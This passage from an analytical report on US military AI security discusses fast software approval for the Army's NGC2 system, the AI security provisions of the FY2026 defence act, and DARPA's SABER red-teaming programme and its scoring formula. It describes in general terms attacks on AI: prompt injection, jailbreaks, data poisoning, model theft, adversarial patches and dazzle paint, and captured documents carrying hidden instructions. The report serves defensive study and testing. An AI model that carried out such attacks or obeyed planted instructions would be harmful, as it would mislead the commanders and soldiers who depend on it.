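Army leaders have repeatedly argued for speed. Dan Driscoll, then Army Secretary, said in July 2026 that the biggest risk was moving too slowly, and the Army's head of acquisition spoke of "speed and acceptable risk" in the same U.S. Army statement. Chiulli's memo shows what can go wrong when software arrives faster than anyone can check it. But slow approval also leaves soldiers exposed, because it delays fixes as well as new features.

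One answer is a *continuous authority to operate*, in which officials approve the developer's process for testing and monitoring a system, and the developer can then release updates without seeking approval for each one. Under the older method, officials approve the system itself at a fixed point and review it again when it changes. In October 2025, a month after the memo, Garciga told Reuters that the Palantir cloud service on which NGC2 relies might receive a continuous authority the following week.

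An invented example shows when each approach is safer. Suppose every update repairs two known flaws and accidentally adds one new flaw. A quick release takes one day and catches no new flaws. A five-day review catches half of them, and a 30-day review catches four in five. The table adds up the days for which flaws stay open, on average, for each update:

| Approach | If users find a new flaw after 30 days | If users find a new flaw after 180 days |
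|---|---|---|
| Release after one day | 32 | 182 |
| Five-day review | 25 | 100 |
| 30-day review | 66 | 96 |

A long review is the worst choice when people find new flaws quickly, because known flaws stay open during the review. If new flaws stay hidden for months, quick release is the worst choice. Fast release is therefore safest for an army that watches its systems closely, but in September 2025 the NGC2 prototype kept no logs of what its users did. A short review does well in both cases, which supports the Army's decision to scan every application automatically before adding it to the system.

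AI models fit this scheme less well than ordinary software does. Soldiers report an application that crashes, but few would notice a detector that has stopped recognising one type of vehicle. New flaws in models are likely to stay hidden longer, so a new model probably needs a longer review than a new map.

The Pentagon is still working out how to combine speed with control. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, signed guidance on AI-assisted software development in August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A draft of the 2027 defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee contains one section on deploying AI models rapidly and another on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

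### What US law requires

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, sets security requirements specifically for AI. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to write a department-wide policy. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, names seven threats that the policy must address:

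- harmful code hidden in the file that stores a model, known as a model serialization attack
- tampering with a model
- leaks of data
- prompt injection
- model extraction, which is a form of model theft
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules
- attacks through suppliers

The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, and requirements for training staff.

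Section 1513 deals with companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. It calls for a security framework covering insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and then for rules that require contractors to follow it. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must weigh the benefits of each requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, which leaves the department to settle the conflict between speed and approval.

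Neither list names evasion. A painted vehicle or a decoy leaves the model, its data and its suppliers untouched, so it fits none of the seven threats in section 1512 well. Both lists are open-ended, so the Pentagon could add evasion on its own, and the Chinese military's link to the CDUPatch research is a reason to do so. The Army is already considering the threat. In March 2026 it asked companies for ways to protect AI from manipulated inputs as well as poisoned data, according to Military Aerospace's *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026).

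The priorities in section 1513 may also mean that frontline units are protected later. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems likely to be of greatest interest to attackers. A small detection model on a platoon's drone is not among the most capable, although the enemy is far more likely to obtain it than to obtain a large model in a guarded data centre. The section also calls for protection in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, so the same detection model could rank much higher if thousands of drones run it.

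Section 1512 also required the Pentagon to review its AI security, identify the gaps and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted three weeks before the deadline that the report was still due. Section 1512 does not require the Pentagon to publish the report, so outsiders may never see its findings on systems such as NGC2. They would learn more from Army Cyber Command's assessments and the full test reports behind GAO's summary than from another statement that NGC2 is ready.

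Another provision, Section 1515, may reach a platoon sooner. It gives the Pentagon until 18 December 2026 to add AI to the cybersecurity training of service members and civilian staff, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025). Soldiers could learn to recognise a fake app, report a lost tablet at once and question a summary without a source, none of which requires battery power or a working link.

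## Testing fielded systems by attacking them

An army can teach soldiers to question a summary that lacks a source, but it must show them a false summary to learn whether the training worked. A red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses, can run that test. Red teams have tested ordinary computer networks for decades, but attacking the AI in a fielded military system is much newer. Laboratory scores and cyber tests are the usual substitutes, and each leaves out part of the risk.

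### What a laboratory score leaves out

Researchers often measure a model's robustness as the share of test images it still gets right under attack. RAND's white-box attack, for example, left its classifier with 8 per cent accuracy. In many such tests, the attacker has the complete model and can alter its input directly.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, warns that laboratory results can mislead. Most laboratory work skips the question of how an enemy would obtain the model or get the altered input to the sensor. It also tends to use single pictures, while a drone films a moving scene in changing light and weather. DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how effective attacks can be and considers it an open question whether real attacks reach that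 bound.

An invented example shows how large the gap between laboratory and field results could be. A printed pattern fools a detector 90 per cent of the time in the laboratory. The enemy has a 30 per cent chance of getting the model it needs to calculate the pattern, the pattern survives dirt, glare and awkward angles 20 per cent of the time, and the operator misses the vehicle half the time. Multiplying these figures gives the attack a 2.7 per cent chance of success. A better detector that cut the laboratory figure to 60 per cent would reduce that chance to 1.8 per cent. With the laboratory figure still at 90 per cent, training operators to spot the vehicle four times in five would reduce it to 1.1 per cent.

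The upper bound applies only to the attack that the laboratory tried. A robustness score for images does not measure how well a system withstands an enemy who corrupts the training data or interferes with the video link, so the system can also be more exposed than its model's score suggests. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the field had concentrated too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and development process around it.

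### What cyber testers miss

Cyber red teams examine whole systems but rarely test the AI in them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none of them reported the earlier steps of scanning a system and breaking into it. Military teams may do more than they publish, though Bastian's account of Pentagon practice describes a similar gap.

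The Pentagon's cyber testing has six phases, which begin with security requirements and end with a full mock attack. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for companies, Bastian (2025) compared AI testing with these phases. Only the first three had any counterpart for AI, so there was no equivalent of the mock attack. The counterparts that did exist were mostly conceptual or looked at weaknesses in isolation.

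A cyber team would have to test AI models differently from the other things it checks, because an attack on a model may work only sometimes. A stolen password, by contrast, normally works every time until someone changes it, so one successful login proves the flaw. If an attack on a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time, a team that tries it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no success and may report that the model is sound. The team would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

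Flaws in AI systems are also often harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software, which engineers can often fix with a small change to the code that the red team can then verify. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have studied altered images for more than a decade with little progress on a general fix. Retraining a detector against one paint scheme may leave it vulnerable to another. Sinha and colleagues recommend that testers record the general weakness separately from each example of it, so that nobody assumes that fixing one example fixes them all.

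Some researchers would keep the two kinds of red team separate because cyber procedures could impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues want to merge them because an attacker takes whichever route is easiest. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) likewise criticises testers for looking for flaws in single models while neglecting how models, users and surroundings interact. The merged approach suits command systems better. In the earlier example of the platoon's false position, a team testing only the chatbot or only the network would have found nothing wrong.

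### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Bastian said in a briefing on 12 March 2025 that nobody had demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings. The briefing called the resulting risks unknown, as did an earlier US government contract notice listed in SAM Daily (2025). DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, calls them "largely unknown". RAND had tested printed patches outdoors before the briefing, but against models it had prepared itself and with no opposing force.

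The statement may have been a little too strong even in 2025. In 2023, photographs showed Russian aircraft with tyres laid across their wings. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Moore's remark suggests that a cheap physical trick can work on real equipment, but it does not show that the tyres caused a weapon to miss an aircraft.

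A clearer wartime attempt followed in June 2026, when Russian military trucks appeared with black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was using drones to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Two outside experts told RFE/RL that the paint could make detectors trained on ordinary green trucks less reliable. One of them, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, expected any single design to work only briefly, since Ukraine could retrain its models and Russia could then repaint. Photographs soon showed a truck with swirls instead of stripes.

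Nobody has published measurements of how well Russia's dazzle paint works against AI drones. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said that Ukraine was adapting but declined to give details. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* reports that analysts have doubts about the paint, because it may do little against thermal cameras and its stripes may make a truck easier for people to see.

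Whether the stripes protect a truck probably depends on how the drone operator works. Brave1's spokesman said a human always authorises the strike. An operator watching one drone's video would notice a striped truck at once, but an operator overseeing several drones might look only where the software had placed a mark. Counting how many striped and plain trucks Ukraine hit would not show whether the stripes work unless both kinds used similar roads at similar times. The trucks show that an army now considers enemy AI worth deceiving, but not how often the deception works.

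### Eight points of attack

SABER is DARPA's attempt to test AI-enabled systems by attacking them under controlled but realistic conditions. Its red team combines four methods: physical objects such as patches and decoys, attacks calculated against AI models, cyber intrusion, and electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals. Bastian said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers knew of separate ways to attack AI but had not fully explored how an enemy might combine them.

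The briefing marks eight points of attack along the path from the battlefield to a working model. The table's examples are illustrative, and its last column gives possible counterparts in command software, which SABER does not test.

| Point of attack | Example against a vehicle or drone | Possible counterpart in a command system |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings where the army gathers training data | Misleading objects placed in view | Staged activity that produces misleading reports |
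| Sensor | A camera blinded by light | A tablet's satellite navigation spoofed |
| Link from sensor to storage | Video corrupted on the way | Spot reports altered or blocked |
| Stored data | Wrong labels on training pictures | A false document in the store a chatbot searches |
| Model | Parameters changed | Parameters of a planning aid changed |
| Live feed to the model | Interference added to the video | Updates delayed, so the planner uses an old map |
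| Information the model gives away | Reactions that reveal what it has learned | Answers from a chatbot on a captured tablet |
| Scene or input during use | A patch on a vehicle | A captured document with hidden instructions |

The red team may use several of these in sequence. DARPA's rules allow it to break into a computer, copy a model's parameters and use them to design a better patch. It may also alter the model so that a vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly, because that would bypass the AI. This rule keeps the experiment focused, but a real enemy would willingly take over the steering. SABER can therefore show that an attack on AI is possible, but not that an enemy would choose it over a simpler one.

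### A ground vehicle, then a drone

The plan has two nine-month series of trials. Each series has four experiments, one at the end of months one, three, six and nine, and each experiment lasts about a week.

| | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Self-driving ground vehicle | Small helicopter-type drone |
| Likely sensors | Colour and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Colour camera, possibly thermal |
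| Normal task | Drive to a goal as fast as it can | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Reduce average speed | Reduce the share of missions that succeed |
| Planned location | West Coast | East Coast |

The first experiment in each series uses only existing tools and gives a baseline. The red team receives no passwords, planted back doors or model parameters in advance. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the trials will also compare different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to very little. This comparison could show how much a captured model helps an enemy against a real military system, whereas RAND's ten-point difference came from tests on small pictures of ships and frogs.

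The trials will also include poisoned training data, attacks designed to escape notice, and a human supervisor whose decisions the red team can try to worsen. SABER will not pay for better defences, although the red team will share its findings. The attackers will have had eight months to improve by the fourth experiment, so the results may understate how well an army could do if it repaired its models between attacks.

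### Scoring the red team

DARPA combines the damage, speed and cheapness of an attack into one measure of red-team effectiveness:

**R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)**

Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. (It is unrelated to the *P* used earlier for harm passed on to other units.) *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three weights, *θ*, sum to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters.

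If an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 kilometres an hour to 10, *P* is 0.5. With *T* at 0.6, *C* at 0.4 and equal weights, the denominator is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5, and *R* is 2. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack makes the denominator smaller and *R* larger. Bastian's briefing calls 1/*R* a proxy for security risk, but a *lower* 1/*R* means a more vulnerable system.

The choice of weights can change the ranking completely:

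| Attack | P | T | C | R with equal weights | R with 80% of the weight on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the vehicle's speed at moderate time and cost | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stops the vehicle at the maximum time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Has no effect, but is instant and free | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, doing nothing scores twice as well as stopping the vehicle. If damage has half the weight, all three attacks score 2. DARPA can avoid the absurd result by giving damage more than half the weight, and it intends to set the weights to suit each series. Readers of any published score would need the weights and the separate values of *P*, *T* and *C*.

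DARPA wants *R* to rise above the baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth. From a baseline of 2 with equal weights, a red team could reach the 40 per cent target without doing any more damage, by cutting time and cost (*T* and *C*) from a combined 1.0 to 0.57. It could also reach the target with the same time and cost by slowing the vehicle to 7 per cent of its normal speed instead of 50 per cent. Both results would give the same *R*, but the difference between them would matter greatly to a commander.

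Averages also hide rare disasters. If an attack sends the vehicle into a ravine at the start of one run in 20 and doesn't affect the other 19, average speed falls by only 5 per cent. The formula also has no term for how likely an enemy is to try the attack, how soon the crew notices it or how much the failure harms the unit. DARPA will set the scales for time and cost from each series' baseline, so an *R* of 2 need not mean the same danger for the vehicle as for the drone.

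### Contracts and results so far

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in November 2025, but at least two of the contracts began on 1 February 2026. HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists 51 bids and an award to Lockheed Martin worth up to $4.7 million, which runs until 31 January 2028. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, and HigherGov (2026) lists the same dates for it. The software company Kitware (2026) announced in May that it had a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

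If DARPA counts its 24 months from February, the ground trials run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone trials from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the four ground-vehicle experiments would have been due by the end of November 2026. No results appear to be public as of early December. Much of the work is classified, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so outsiders may have to wait for a summary or never see the scores.

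### From vehicles to command software

SABER leaves out much of the AI that a brigade's staff uses. In its answers to bidders, DARPA excluded language models and said cyber attacks on command and control nodes were of no interest. It also told bidders to assume each vehicle or drone would operate independently. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models. But one such effort, Gray Swan's contest, used civilian scenarios, with no forged spot reports, jammed radios or staff working through the night.

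The trials will still provide evidence about the first step towards a false command picture. NGC2 takes detections from drones, so false or missing entries in its data layer would seem more likely if a red team could regularly fool a drone's detector in the field. They would seem less likely if the red team usually failed, at least for similar sensors and models. Neither result would show what happens after a detection reaches a planning aid.

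Damage to a plan is also harder to measure than a drop in a vehicle's speed, which observers can see within minutes. A brigade that moves its reserve to the wrong ford may have been deceived or may have made a reasonable guess, and the consequences may take a day to appear. A false report can also pass through a command system to units that the red team never attacked, and average speed and mission success do not measure that spread.

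An army could adapt SABER's method by planting false sightings in a large exercise. Referees who knew the truth would record how many sightings changed an order, how long each stayed in the system and how many other units received it. The earlier comparison between companies and a division used invented values for these quantities. Planting some sightings through company tablets and others through the division's own computers would test whether forward nodes are easier to fool.

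Referees would need about 80 false sightings at each level to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the success rates assumed earlier, 40 per cent against a company and 20 per cent against a division. With only 20 at each level, those rates would mean eight successes against four, a gap that chance could easily produce. The 160 false reports would be a small addition to the 25,000 or more that the 101st Airborne's brigade received in its exercise.
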